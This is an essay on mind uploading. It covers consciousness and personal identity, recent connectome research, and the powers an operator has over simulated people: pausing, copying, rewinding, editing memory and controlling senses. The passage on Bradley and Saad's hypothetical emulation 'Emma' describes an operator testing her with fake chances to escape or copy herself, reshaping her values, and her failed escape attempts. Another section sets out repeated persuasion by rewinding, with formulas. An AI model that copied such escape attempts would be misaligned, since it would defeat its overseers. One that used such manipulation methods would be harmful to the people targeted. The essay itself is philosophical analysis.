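# Operator power over uploaded and simulated minds, and protection against tampering with their environment

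## Uploaded persons and the people who run them

Whole brain emulation, or mind uploading, is a proposed technology for copying a particular brain into software closely enough that the software behaves as that brain would. Nobody has done it for a human yet, or convincingly for an animal. Philosophers took an early interest because the idea forces a choice on two old questions, what a mind is and what makes someone the same person over time. Because an uploaded person would need a computer to run on, the idea also raises a newer question about the power held by whoever controls that computer.

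A simulated person is any person whose mind runs as software, whether the software began as a brain scan or was written by a programmer. The operator is whoever controls the machine, such as a hospital, a firm, a government or a relative with a rented server. An outsider is anyone else who might want to interfere, such as a thief after a trade secret that the person knows. The operator can pause, copy, edit or deceive the simulated person, and an outsider who breaks in can do much the same. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) quotes a warning from Anders Sandberg, a philosopher who pioneered the ethics of emulation, that anybody with access to the system could erase or change the software and data that make up the person.

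### How an emulation would work

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a technical survey of the field, divides brain emulation into stages. Researchers first record activity in a living brain, with electrodes or with fluorescent markers that light up as neurons fire. The next stage is the scan, which currently destroys the tissue. Technicians preserve the brain chemically after death, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and photograph each section in an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons through the images, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a wiring diagram of which neurons connect to which.

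The recordings matter because a wiring diagram leaves out much of the information a model needs, such as the exact strength of each synapse (the junction between two neurons), its delay, and the electrical properties of each cell (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). Modellers fit these values to recordings where they have them and guess the rest. They also choose how detailed each model neuron is. The simplest kind adds up its inputs and fires when the sum crosses a threshold. More detailed kinds, which take more computation, simulate the ion channels in the cell membrane.

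Last, the model needs sensory input and a body to control. Programmers encode light, sound and touch as input to the right sensory neurons, and decode the model's output into the movements of a robot or a virtual body. If the body is virtual, the operator's programs supply the upload's whole environment, including any messages from the physical world.

Zanichelli and colleagues keep the word "simulation" for something weaker than emulation, following a distinction that Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in 2008. A simulation in their sense matches what a brain puts out. An emulation matches it by reproducing the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model that has learned from someone's diary. Ask it about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions and it will probably make one up, whereas an emulation would either have the memory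 or report that it has none. So a chatbot that imitates a dead relative is not an upload, however good the imitation. ("Simulated person" is a broader term, and covers any person in software.)

A simulated person need not be an upload. A programmer might build a mind from scratch inside a virtual world, or two uploads might have a child whose mind blends theirs. Such a person never had a body and has no memories of the physical world to compare their surroundings with, though the philosopher David Chalmers argues that their beliefs would still be mostly true. They also have no family outside the simulation and no earlier self who could have agreed to the arrangement. An upload seems to have all of these, which is why it matters so much whether an upload is the same person as the original.

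### Would the software feel anything?

Whether an emulation can feel anything depends on what makes a brain feel anything. Functionalists define a mental state by its causes and effects. Pain is whatever state is typically caused by bodily damage and in turn causes distress, wincing and a wish for it to stop, regardless of the material involved. If functionalism is right, an emulation with the same causal organisation as a brain has the same pains. Chomanski reports a shorter argument for nearly the same conclusion. Tyler Bancroft (2013) argues that brain cells obey physics, that mathematics can describe them to any precision, and that computers can solve the mathematics, so we have to consider that an emulation might be conscious. But this argument shows only that a computer could correctly calculate what a brain does. To conclude that the emulation would have experiences, we still need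 functionalism or something like it.

Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995) contains the best-known argument for that step. Suppose surgeons replace one neuron in your head with a chip that takes the same inputs and passes the same outputs to its neighbours. They then replace the others one by one until no neurons are left. Every chip does what its neuron did, so your behaviour never changes, including what you say about what you see and feel.

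If the all-silicon brain at the end feels nothing, then experience either stopped all at once or faded. If it stopped, a single neuron among some 86 billion made the difference between full consciousness and none, which would be a very odd law of nature. If it faded, somewhere in the middle there is a person with a dim experience of red who sincerely reports a vivid one. This person's reasoning and attention are sound, but they are mistaken about their own experience and have no way to find out. Chalmers finds this hard to believe and concludes that the experience stays. A second thought experiment aims to show that it also keeps its character. In it, a silicon duplicate of part of the brain sits next to the original, with a switch between them. If silicon gave blue where neurons give red, flipping the switch back and forth would change the person's colours each time without the person noticing.

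Chalmers's argument can be challenged on three points. First, people can be badly wrong about their own experience. Some patients with brain damage deny that they are blind, although they also reason badly about it, and Chalmers's half-replaced person doesn't. Second, the claim that a chip could do everything a neuron does, including chemical signalling, is an empirical guess. Third, the argument is about replacing parts in a working brain, while an emulation would probably run on ordinary processors, which do the calculations in whatever order suits the hardware. Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch think this difference matters because their integrated information theory ties consciousness to a system's physical causal structure. They conclude that even a perfect emulation on a conventional computer would feel nothing. Chalmers thinks the brain's organisation carries over however the computer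 schedules its work, but the neuron-by-neuron argument doesn't settle this disagreement.

An older objection comes from biology. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. By following the rules, the man produces answers that pass for a native speaker's without understanding any of them. To address brain emulation, Searle then imagined the man operating a system of water pipes whose valves correspond to the synapses in a Chinese speaker's brain. The system gives the right answers, but Searle claims that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He argues that the pipes copy only the formal pattern of neurons firing, and not whatever it is about real neurons that produces understanding, just as a computer model of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

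The usual reply is that the man is only a part of the system, and that the understanding would belong to the whole. Searle's rainstorm comparison is also weak support for his view. A simulated rainstorm gets nothing wet, but a computer that models an adding machine really does add. The two sides disagree about whether minds are more like wetness or more like addition, and the intuition about the pipes mostly restates one side's view. Searle probably does establish the narrower point that good behaviour doesn't prove understanding.

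Eric Mandelbaum (2022), as Chomanski reports him, makes the biological worry more specific. Consciousness may arise from the way neurons code information and exchange it between electrical and chemical formats, and it may need this specific hardware. A model at the level of whole neurons would then fail to reproduce it. Chomanski concludes that an emulation would have to copy the brain in much finer detail, perhaps below the level of the neuron. That follows if consciousness depends on fine structure, and the obstacle is then the resources needed to copy it, but if consciousness depends on the material itself, no emulation will be conscious. Chomanski leaves the dispute open and assumes that emulation has enough chance of success to make its ethics worth studying.

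Experiments may not settle whether emulations are conscious. In an interview for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg looked forward to a human emulation whom people could ask whether it is conscious and in pain. But a faithful emulation would answer as its original would have, and the original would have said yes. Engineers can find out which biological details affect behaviour, but they would miss any that affect only experience. In the meantime, Sandberg advises assuming that emulations feel and treating them well. This seems right for pain, where caution requires fairly little sacrifice. Caution would require more once cheap copies start to claim votes and shares of the original's property, which Sandberg also expects.

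### Would it be the same person?

An upload could be conscious and still be a different person from the one scanned. Sandberg expects scanning to destroy the original brain, so the procedure may amount to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success.

On psychological theories of identity, which go back to John Locke, a person continues wherever their memories, intentions and character continue in the right way, so uploading can count as survival. On biological theories, a person is a human organism, which dies in the scanner, and whoever wakes up in the computer is someone else with that person's memories. Copying is a problem for the psychological theories because, if the same file runs on two machines, two people wake up with equal claims to be the original, and they can't both be that person since they are different people. Derek Parfit concluded in *Reasons and Persons* (1984)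 that psychological continuity is what matters, not identity, and that a person can have it with two successors at once. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, about 54 per cent of respondents thought or leaned towards thinking that uploading is death, and about 27 per cent that it is survival.

If the upload is conscious and is the same person as the original, all the worries about operators apply, and the operator has control over someone with a marriage, debts, secrets and promises from their earlier life.

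If the upload is conscious but is a new person, that doesn't make any treatment of it more acceptable, because a new person can feel as much pain as the original. But the original's consent doesn't cover the upload. Suppose a woman signs an agreement before her scan to work for ten years in return for running costs. If the person who wakes up is someone else, the operator is holding a person who never agreed to the terms but wrongly believes she did. That looks worse than the case where uploading preserves identity. A mind created inside a simulation is in a similar position, but without the false memory of signing.

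If the upload isn't conscious, it can't suffer, and the worries about cruelty and captivity no longer apply. The worries about its output remain. Output here means anything that leaves the simulation and has effects outside it, such as work, advice, testimony or a decision. Software that reasons exactly as this woman did still has her passwords and what her clients told her. The operator can question it and use the answers against her family, or against her if the scan left her alive. An outsider who wants to change a decision the software will make has the same reason to tamper whether or not the software is conscious.

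### Agar's bet

In *Humanity's End* (2010), Nicholas Agar argues that a prudent person would decline to upload, because the upload might not be conscious. He models the choice on Pascal's wager. If Searle is wrong, the person who uploads gains new powers and perhaps a much longer life. If Searle is right, the person dies and leaves behind a machine that only acts like them. Agar expects that by the time uploading works, medicine will offer a long and healthy life to people who stay biological, so they lose comparatively little by declining.

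Neil Levy replied in *Searle's Wager* (2011) that a rule against acts which might mean death forbids far too much, and that uploading is less likely to be fatal than Agar supposes. It helps to write the bet down. Let *p* be the chance that uploading kills, *U* the value of life as an upload and *B* the value of the biological life one would otherwise have, with death at zero. Uploading is the better bet only if

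(1 − *p*) × *U* > *B*, or equivalently *p* < 1 − *B*/*U*.

If life as an upload is worth a tenth more than the alternative, uploading is worthwhile only if the risk is below about 9 per cent. If that life is worth ten times as much, any risk below 90 per cent is acceptable. For someone who is dying anyway, the value of the alternative, *B*, is close to zero, so almost any risk is acceptable. Agar's case is therefore good for healthy people who expect modest gains, but weak for the terminally ill.

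The formula accounts for the operator only through *U*, which averages over all the operators an upload might have. A person whom an operator keeps running in pain, or in a fabricated world, may have a life worth less than nothing and no means of ending it. If such outcomes weigh enough in the average, uploading is a bad bet even when *p* is zero. Certainty about functionalism removes Agar's reason for declining to upload but strengthens this one, because the suffering would then be real.

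### What researchers have shown, and what they have announced

Complete wiring diagrams exist only for small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues count about ten for the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, and several for the fruit fly. For the mouse, the largest dense reconstruction is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. The largest for humans covers a similar volume, and people have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Recording neurons' activity lags behind mapping them, and nobody has yet recorded more than nine tenths of any animal's neurons simultaneously at the level of single cells.

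Most of the recent news concerns flies. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the adult fly brain with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Mineault explains that it is about as simple as such a model can be. Every neuron has the same settings, and one constant, which the team found by trial and error, scales the strength of every connection. The model could still predict which neurons respond to a stimulus and identify pathways behind feeding and grooming, which shows that the wiring alone determines a good deal.

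In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up whose fly team includes Shiu, connected this model to a virtual body, and its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the company's technical account, is much more modest. Every 15 milliseconds the program turns events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons, updates the brain model and reads the activity of a few of the fly's more than a thousand "descending" neurons, which carry commands to the body. It passes these readings to controllers that can already make the body walk. The engineers chose some of these mappings by hand. The fly's vision hardly affects its behaviour, and learning and hormones are largely missing.

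*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a newsletter essay on the episode, makes probably the decisive criticism, that the video would look much the same if the brain were replaced with a short script (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk). Within weeks, Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington had demonstrated the problem. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, reported that the group connected a simulated worm connectome to a virtual fly's body and trained the combination, and the worm's network drove the fly. Andregg's defence was that uploading comes in levels. The essay points out that, by that standard, Shiu's model was already a partial upload before Eon worked with it.

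Better data followed in September 2026, when Google and the Janelia Research Campus published a complete map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* presents it as the largest brain map so far, and the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* puts it at over 166,000 neurons. Eon's fly had no nerve cord, which is the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord. Hobbyists soon used the map to play video games. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find, and most of them did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. In one demonstration, a fly plays the rhythm game Beat Saber, but its creator admitted that it had overlearned a single track and couldn't play others.

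The main result in mice is the scale of a cortex model that a team from the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions ran on the Fugaku supercomputer. The model has nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic*. The team drew on databases of cell types and connections, so the model is not a copy of any particular mouse and could not have inherited a mouse's memories.

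Everything else is still at the planning stage. Eon intends to emulate a whole mouse brain, with 70 million neurons, within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The wiring map this requires, a mouse connectome, doesn't exist yet. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that making one could take up to 17 years and that human proofreading alone would cost 7 to 21 billion dollars. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* now estimates about five years and 100 million dollars, thanks to better ways of enlarging, labelling and tracing neurons.

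On 2 November 2026, Stanford announced a project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, which it hopes to collect over five years. Functional MRI, one of the team's two methods, can't resolve single neurons, so the result would be a simulation at best by the definitions of Zanichelli and colleagues. It would also combine the participants' data and so wouldn't be a copy of any one person.

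The Asimov Press essay forecasts that a human brain will run on a computer within a few decades. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a living mammal's brain will stay extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. Anyone building a human emulation would then have to infer how most of the brain's cells behave from their structure, which nobody yet knows how to do.

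## What an operator can do to a simulated person

A running emulation consists of a program and a large body of data. The data record the strength of every connection, the electrical state of every model neuron, and the state of the virtual body and its surroundings. From these the program works out the next moment. Someone who can read and write the data can treat the person much as an office worker treats a document: save it, close it, duplicate it, change a line, or go back to yesterday's version. (Encryption might one day let a computer run a person whose data its owner can't read or alter.)

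Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, explained why emulations are easier to harm than other people. Their bodies are not self-contained, so they survive only while hardware they may not control keeps working. Some violations, such as illicit copying, would also be undetectable to the victim. A biological person has their own heart and lungs, and anyone who wants to drug or operate on them has to reach them first and usually leaves physical evidence.

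*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) gives the fullest list of what could go wrong, using an invented case. In 2080 a company called OpenMind makes an emulation named Emma by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. It then tests and alters her until it considers her safe and useful enough to rent out. Bradley and Saad don't predict that this will happen. In their example, OpenMind uses nearly every power an operator has, for ordinary commercial reasons.

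### Stopping, deleting and changing speed

An operator can pause a simulated person by stopping the computation. If the data stay on a disk, the person can resume a minute or a century later. They experience no gap, because nothing happens in their mind while the program is idle, and they finish the thought they were having. They could detect the pause by comparing a clock inside the simulation with one outside, but the operator sets the inside clock and decides whether they can see the outside one. An anaesthetist has a similar power, but the patient has normally agreed to it and can tell afterwards that they were unconscious, because they wake up in a different room with a sore throat.

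Deletion means erasing the data and every backup. It is closest to killing, although it needs no violence and the victim may feel nothing. If a backup from last week survives, the nature of the act is less clear. On Parfit's view of what matters, the loss may be no worse than a week's amnesia. Bradley and Saad judge deletion more harshly when OpenMind leaves nothing of a copy of Emma behind. They count each such copy as a distinct person whom the company has destroyed.

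An operator can also refuse to delete a simulated person. In a talk described in io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, Sandberg raised the case of an emulation whose life isn't worth living, or who can't express any wishes. He asked when we should end the life of such a person, and whether we would otherwise store them indefinitely. People in storage don't suffer, but they have no say in who restarts them or why.

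The operator can change a person's speed by giving the program more or less computing time for each simulated second. If the virtual world changes speed too, everything inside seems normal. Only live contact with the physical world reveals the change, because people there seem to talk far too slowly or too fast.

The faster a simulated person runs, the longer any neglect lasts for them. At a thousand times normal speed, an operator who leaves someone in a locked virtual room and goes home for ten hours has left them there for nearly fourteen months. *What are the ethical challenges related to whole brain emulation?*, an entry in an online list of questions and answers, warns that an emulation could live through hundreds of years in minutes or hours with nobody checking on its wellbeing. Fitting even one hundred years into an hour would mean running the person about 877,000 times faster than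 real time. Large simulations today run much slower than real time. Bradley and Saad mention a supercomputer model of the human cerebellum, with about 68 billion neurons, that ran 600 times slower.

An operator can exclude someone by slowing them down. A person running at a hundredth of normal speed who has 24 hours to answer a legal notice gets about 14 minutes to think about it. They would see their friends grow old in what felt like a few months. Sandberg's talk included the idea of "time-rate rights", under which an emulation could insist on living in real time to take part in the rest of society. The closest existing power is probably a jailer's, but a jailer can't set the speed at which a prisoner experiences time.

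### Copying

To copy a simulated person, the operator duplicates the data and runs the program on the duplicate. Reading a file doesn't change it, so the original notices nothing. The copy remembers the same life and, if the operator has also duplicated the surroundings, wakes up in what looks like the same room. Unless somebody tells them, both will go on believing there is only one of them. A thief who breaks in can do this too, so Eckersley and Sandberg's (2014) case for open emulation software depends on whether the computers can be kept secure.

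No power over biological people comes very close to the power to copy a simulated person. A clone would share someone's genes but none of their memories. An employer can film an expert at work and use the film to teach other people some of the expert's skill, but the expert can refuse to be filmed. A simulated expert's refusal counts for much less, because the operator needs only one copy who, in some mood or under some misapprehension, says yes. OpenMind plans to split research problems into parts, give each part to a new copy of Emma, and keep that copy only until she reports her answer.

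Copying also lets the operator run experiments. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Holden Karnofsky describes how a researcher with two copies of one person could change a single thing and compare the results. This would make it easier to learn whether, say, meditation helps. People who meditate differ in many other ways from people who don't, and randomised trials are expensive and often inconclusive. Karnofsky mostly imagines people experimenting on themselves, for example by trying hundreds of approaches to a problem and keeping the most successful copy. He adds that such experiments could allow an enormous amount of abuse if nobody protected informed consent.

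An operator could try an offer, a threat or a lie on a series of copies of a simulated person, then use on the original whichever version worked best. The original would experience this as an ordinary conversation with someone who understood them very well.

### Rewinding and repeated persuasion

An operator can rewind a simulated person by restoring an earlier saved state. That state contains all of the person's memories, so whatever they learned or decided after the save disappears. They can't tell from their own memories that this has happened, and evidence survives only in places the operator didn't restore, such as a friend's inbox. Doctors have a weak form of this power, because sedatives such as midazolam can stop patients from forming memories of a procedure. But the patient's body still bruises and heals, and the hospital's clock still shows that time has passed.

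OpenMind rewinds Emma to make her more productive. It finds that she does many bureaucratic tasks best when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a nice holiday, so it keeps returning her to that state. It also erases her memory regularly, even when she has done nothing wrong, so that she has no chance to form subversive plans. This is effective because resistance normally takes preparation.

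Rewinding also makes persuasion more effective. Suppose a bank's former head of security has become an upload, and the operator wants a password from her. She is loyal and careful, so any one attempt to persuade her has a 1 per cent chance of success. If she were biological, the attempts would soon get harder, because she would remember the earlier ones and call a lawyer. But if the operator rewinds her after each refusal, she remembers none of the earlier attempts, and each new one has the same 1 per cent chance.

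If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* at 1 per cent and 500 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3 per cent. Sixty-nine attempts are enough for even odds. If each conversation takes half an hour, 500 of them take a little over ten days at normal speed, or half an hour if the operator runs 500 copies side by side.

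The formula assumes that the attempts differ. A deterministic program that starts from the same state and receives the same input gives the same output, so an operator who rewinds the security chief and repeats the same words 500 times will get the same refusal each time. To learn anything new, the operator has to vary something, such as the wording, who seems to be speaking, or the news the chief has heard that morning. If the model contains artificial noise to imitate the randomness of real neurons, changing the noise would also work.

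The attempts won't be fully independent either. Five hundred versions of one threat may all fail for the same reason. The operator may also have misjudged the person. Suppose half of all security chiefs would never give up a password, and each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of working on any one of the others. The average is still 1 per cent per attempt, but after 500 attempts the operator has succeeded with about half of the chiefs, and further attempts hardly help. So a firm enough principle protects someone from repeated persuasion in a way that ordinary reluctance does not.

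But the operator remembers every failure and can use it to improve the next attempt. The chance of success may then rise with repeated attempts, a possibility the formula leaves out.

When the security chief finally agrees, as far as she knows, somebody gave her a good reason once and she accepted it. Her agreement is poor evidence of what she wants, for the same reason that one favourable drug trial is poor evidence that the drug works if the company has hidden 499 unfavourable ones. The same applies to testimony, contracts and votes from anyone whom someone else can rewind.

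### Editing memory and motivation

The operator edits a person by changing numbers in the model, for example by weakening the synapses that hold a particular memory or changing how strongly a reward affects later behaviour. Surgeons can remove brain tissue and psychiatrists can prescribe drugs that lift a mood, but both work far more crudely. Parents shape their children's motives more deeply than either does, but this takes years and the child can argue back.

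The best parallel is Chomanski's thought experiment about a person with an implant that can completely change their personality, intelligence and moods, or kill them at once. Someone else controls the implant remotely. It is indestructible, and its host doesn't know it is there. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza describe a simulation's manager as having similar "godlike powers".

A careless edit to a simulated person's mind might leave clues, such as a diary entry about a holiday they can't remember. A careful edit would be very hard for the person to detect, because they would have to assess it with the edited mind. If the operator gives someone a passion for tax law, it will feel like their own, and they will probably be able to explain why they enjoy it.

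OpenMind's engineers flag patterns in Emma's thinking that they dislike, and software then adjusts her until the patterns are gone. It does this partly by causing stress, anxiety or fear whenever she has an unwanted thought, until she stops having it. She ends up holding her new values deeply, and they feel authentic to her. The company also gives her a strong aversion to reflecting on her values, which protects the other edits by removing her main reason to look for them.

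### Controlling the senses and cutting off contact

A person with a virtual body perceives only what the operator's programs supply. Karnofsky points out that this gives whoever controls the environment "almost unlimited control" over the person in it. The operator can change the weather, the text of a newspaper, or the voice on the telephone. A well-meaning operator could also use this power to benefit people greatly. The software could prevent people from hitting each other by not transmitting the sensation of a punch, and no one would need to suffer from cancer. Karnofsky therefore thinks it matters a great deal who holds the power and whether digital people have enforceable rights.

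The person might catch a mistake, such as a page that reads differently the second time, but an operator who sees them frown can pause the simulation, fix the page and rewind to a moment before they looked. The closest equivalent for a biological person is a parent's power over a very small child, who knows about the world outside the home mostly from what the parent shows them, but children eventually grow up and check for themselves. The company OpenMind often tricks Emma into believing that she has escaped into the physical world, and offers her what look like chances to copy herself, change her own goals or exterminate her enemies. When she makes the wrong choice, the company erases the episode from her memory, adjusts her and tests her again.

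An operator can cut off a person's contact with others by no longer passing on their messages. The person will usually notice because nobody answers. Of the operator's powers, this one most resembles ordinary imprisonment, and Emma experiences it that way. After OpenMind eventually tells her what and where she is, she says that she would prefer to leave, but the company's security measures defeat each of her attempts to escape. Human prisoners can at least see the walls, and in many countries they have a right to a lawyer. An operator may also be able to hide the isolation by faking replies. A program that had learned a friend's style could probably manage short messages, and if the friend is also an upload, a stolen copy of them would do much better.

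Contact with outsiders can expose an operator's use of the other powers. A friend will be puzzled if an upload has forgotten a conversation they had the day before, and old colleagues may wonder why the upload's interests have suddenly changed. An operator who wants to rewind or edit someone secretly therefore has to control their correspondence too, or choose someone who has no contact with outsiders. Minds created inside a simulation are the most vulnerable to secret tampering, since they start with no friends outside it.

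### How the powers combine

The best-known illustration of these powers working together is "Lena" (2021), a short story by qntm written as a future encyclopaedia entry about the first working scan of a human brain. A young researcher named Miguel Acevedo agrees to the scan but loses control of the file, and people around the world use copies of him for experiments and cheap labour. Through long trial and error, they have learned what to tell a new copy, including which false date to give him, so that he starts work in good spirits. After hundreds of hours of menial work he flags, and later he rebels, at which point the user can start a fresh copy.

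qntm has since written that "Lena" isn't about uploading, and the story works best as a parable about how employers already treat workers whom they never have to meet. It doesn't count as evidence about what emulation would be like. But the method its characters use follows from the powers above, and none of them needs to understand Acevedo's brain. They need copies to experiment on, control over what each copy sees, and a way to start again after a failure. With those they can search for a set of circumstances in which he cooperates.

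Determinism hinders such a search, because repeating an identical attempt is useless. Once the search has succeeded, determinism helps the operator, because the same saved state and the same words will produce the same cheerful worker every time, in as many copies as the operator can run. A real operator would probably go further than the people in the story by persuading one copy, saving him after he has agreed, and starting all the others from that saved state.

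Karnofsky imagines a similar combination on the scale of a society. The ruler of a community of digital people could reprogram their world to return to an earlier state, inhabitants included, whenever someone else is about to take power. The inhabitants couldn't organise against the ruler for long, because each reset would undo their efforts and erase their memories of them. Someone outside could still destroy or hack the server, unless it was light-years away by then. Karnofsky finds this disturbing, but notes that a community could use the same method to make sure that no dictator ever succeeds.

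### What holds an operator back

An operator can easily make a general change to a brain model, but a precise change is hard. A memory of a sister is probably spread over many synapses that also help to store other things, and the wiring diagram doesn't show which synapses store which memories. To make someone forget only her sister, an operator would have to find the right connections among trillions and then check for damage in every part of her mind that used them. Rewinding her to a time before the sisters met would be far simpler, but it would also erase everything else she had learned and experienced since then.

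*Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*, a forum post, predicts the opposite, that emulations will be very easy to alter and improve on defined measures of performance. People who want productive workers would then prefer the improved versions, which after enough changes would no longer be emulations of anyone's brain. Both views may be right, but about different jobs. To raise a score, an operator can try thousands of random changes on thousands of copies and keep whatever works, without knowing why it works. This method doesn't protect anything the score leaves out, such as a sense of humour or the ability to enjoy music. Operators who care only about the score may therefore be able to edit freely, but editing is harder for those who need the rest of the person to stay the same.

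Damaged minds also tend to work badly. Emma's first versions are barely coherent. Later ones are in a state like dreaming or psychosis, in which they plausibly have feelings but can do little useful work, and OpenMind needs a huge amount of trial and error to get beyond that. This discourages reckless editing of people whose work the operator wants, but it doesn't help the early versions. Nor does it help people whom the operator wants for research, since an emulation could be in constant distress and still be good enough to run as a test subject. Some research would damage emulations on purpose. Bradley and Saad cite a 2024 project that simulated the brain networks involved in Parkinson's disease, whose researchers remarked that virtual interventions have no limitations, unlike experiments on human subjects. There is little reason to think that their model felt anything, but the same remark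 about a full emulation would be alarming.

Computing costs money, which limits repeated persuasion. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the operator can expect to spend *c*/*p* before succeeding. If *p* is 1 per cent, the answer has to be worth more than the cost of a hundred attempts. While computing remains expensive, this would rule out much petty manipulation, but it wouldn't protect someone who knows the password to a bank, because the password is worth more than the attempts would cost.

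An operator who needs a simulated person to work willingly has further reasons for restraint. Someone who checks the safety of bridges or gives legal advice can do the job badly in ways that are hard to detect. A resentful worker has a motive to do so, and an exhausted one may do so by accident. Employers of biological experts have the same problem, and often address it by treating them well. An operator could instead keep restoring the simulated person to a contented state, but this works only for jobs that can be finished between resets. Resetting a lawyer to the start of a two-year case would erase everything she had learned about its documents and witnesses, and she would have to begin the case again.

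## Whether such power is wrong when it is not abused

An operator might hold all these powers and never misuse them. For example, a careful and generous woman might run her brother's emulation on a machine in her house, pay for the electricity, leave his mind alone and pass on his letters. She could still rewrite his memories whenever she liked. Philosophers disagree about whether she wrongs him just by having that power. The disagreement matters in practice because well-meaning operators will probably want to keep their powers, if only for emergencies.

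### Vulnerability and its degrees

Vrousalis (2013), in *Exploitation, Vulnerability, and Social Domination*, imagines some people stuck in a deep pit where there are mudslides. They are vulnerable to the mud, and we can describe their predicament without mentioning anyone else. Now suppose a woman higher up has a rope and could easily throw it down. The people below her are then vulnerable to her too, because what happens to them depends on what she decides. On Vrousalis's account, one person (B) is vulnerable to another (A) in this second way if three conditions hold:

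1. B lacks something that B needs in order to flourish.
2. B can get it only from A.
3. A is free to withhold it.

Vrousalis offers these as sufficient conditions, so there may be other ways to be vulnerable. Chomanski treats them as a full definition of extreme vulnerability, then relaxes each condition to get milder degrees. B is less vulnerable if several people could supply the thing, if it is merely helpful, or if something limits A's freedom to refuse.

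The suppliers have to be independent. Vrousalis describes three thugs, each too weak to rob a man alone. One of them gets the man's money by threatening him with all three, then runs off without sharing it. In the same way, five hosting firms that agree never to accept each other's runaway customers amount to one firm. Chomanski notes that rivalry between suppliers has the opposite effect if one becomes more willing to help B whenever another becomes less willing.

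A simulated person is extremely vulnerable by this measure. They need computing power at every moment, and unless somebody imposes a rule, the operator can withhold it for any reason or none. There may be many other possible suppliers, since any large enough computer would do, but only the operator can send the person's data to one, and the operator can refuse. Moving may not end the operator's power either, because data moves by copying. Unless the operator deletes the old file, one successor wakes up on the new computer and another remains under the operator's control.

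Counting suppliers is less helpful for the power to edit. A person needs others to leave their mind alone, and each additional administrator with access makes this less likely, because any one of them can damage it. If ten administrators each have an independent 1 per cent chance of abusing their access in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent. A simulated person is safest when many suppliers can run them and very few people can edit them.

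### Children, friends and air passengers

Many people depend heavily on others without anyone thinking it wrong. Small children rely on their parents to keep them alive, and philosophers disagree about whether this is bad for the children. Chomanski thinks such dependence would be bad for an adult if it went on indefinitely. A simulated person could have an adult's mind and remain as dependent as an infant for as long as they ran. Children become less dependent as they grow up, but a simulated person might grow wiser for a century and still have no control over the computer running them. Chomanski adds that parents usually have a special bond with their children, which restrains them, and that the makers of emulations are unlikely to have such a bond.

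Adults make themselves vulnerable to friends and lovers, and their lives are better for it. Vrousalis thinks that some vulnerability is part of what makes love good, and that it tends to be mutual over a lifetime. But Chomanski points out that people choose their friends and don't usually need them to stay alive. The brother's vulnerability also isn't mutual, since he can hurt his sister's feelings but can't switch her off.

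Air passengers depend on other people for their survival, but they choose to fly, and the flight is over in a few hours. The pilot also has a strong reason to land safely because she is on the plane too, whereas an operator can delete somebody without risking their own life.

### The genie's offer

Chomanski finds general moral theories too controversial to rely on, so he works out when it is permissible to make someone this vulnerable by reasoning from cases on which he expects nearly everyone to agree. The cases involve the implant described earlier, which lets someone remotely change its host's personality or kill the host.

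A man named Balthasar lives in a world with many frozen embryos that will probably never develop. A genie offers to turn one of them into a child with a good chance of a decent life. The genie will also give the child the implant, which Balthasar alone will control. If he refuses, the genie will disappear and the embryo will lose its chance of a life. Everyone in this world, including Balthasar, always does what justice requires. Chomanski thinks it is permissible for Balthasar to accept, and for the genie to make the offer without vetting or monitoring him, because nobody will exploit the child's vulnerability.

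In a second version, people are thoroughly selfish and often enjoy making others suffer. Balthasar would clearly be wrong to accept, and the genie would be wrong to offer. Supervision wouldn't help, since the supervisors would be just as cruel.

The real world is somewhere in between. Chomanski assumes for simplicity that it contains mostly self-interested people, plus some saints and some sadists. An ordinary Balthasar wouldn't go out of his way to hurt the child, but he might neglect the child when their interests conflicted, or not know how to help. Chomanski leaves open whether this Balthasar may accept. He concludes that the answer depends, at least largely, on what we can expect people to do with the power. Because regulators are ordinary people too, he wants institutions that make it in people's interest to protect simulated people.

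The cases show that expected use matters a great deal, since it is the only thing that differs between the two extreme worlds. They are weaker evidence that nothing else matters, because in each version the child's only alternative to life with the implant is no life at all. We might let the ideal Balthasar accept because a decent life is worth having, and still think something is wrong with the arrangement.

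To test this, suppose the child is now thirty and has learned about the implant. She asks Balthasar to remove it, which he could do without any downside. He refuses, saying there is no need because he will never use it. Even if he is telling the truth, he seems to be wronging her, yet she would have no grounds for complaint if only expected use mattered.

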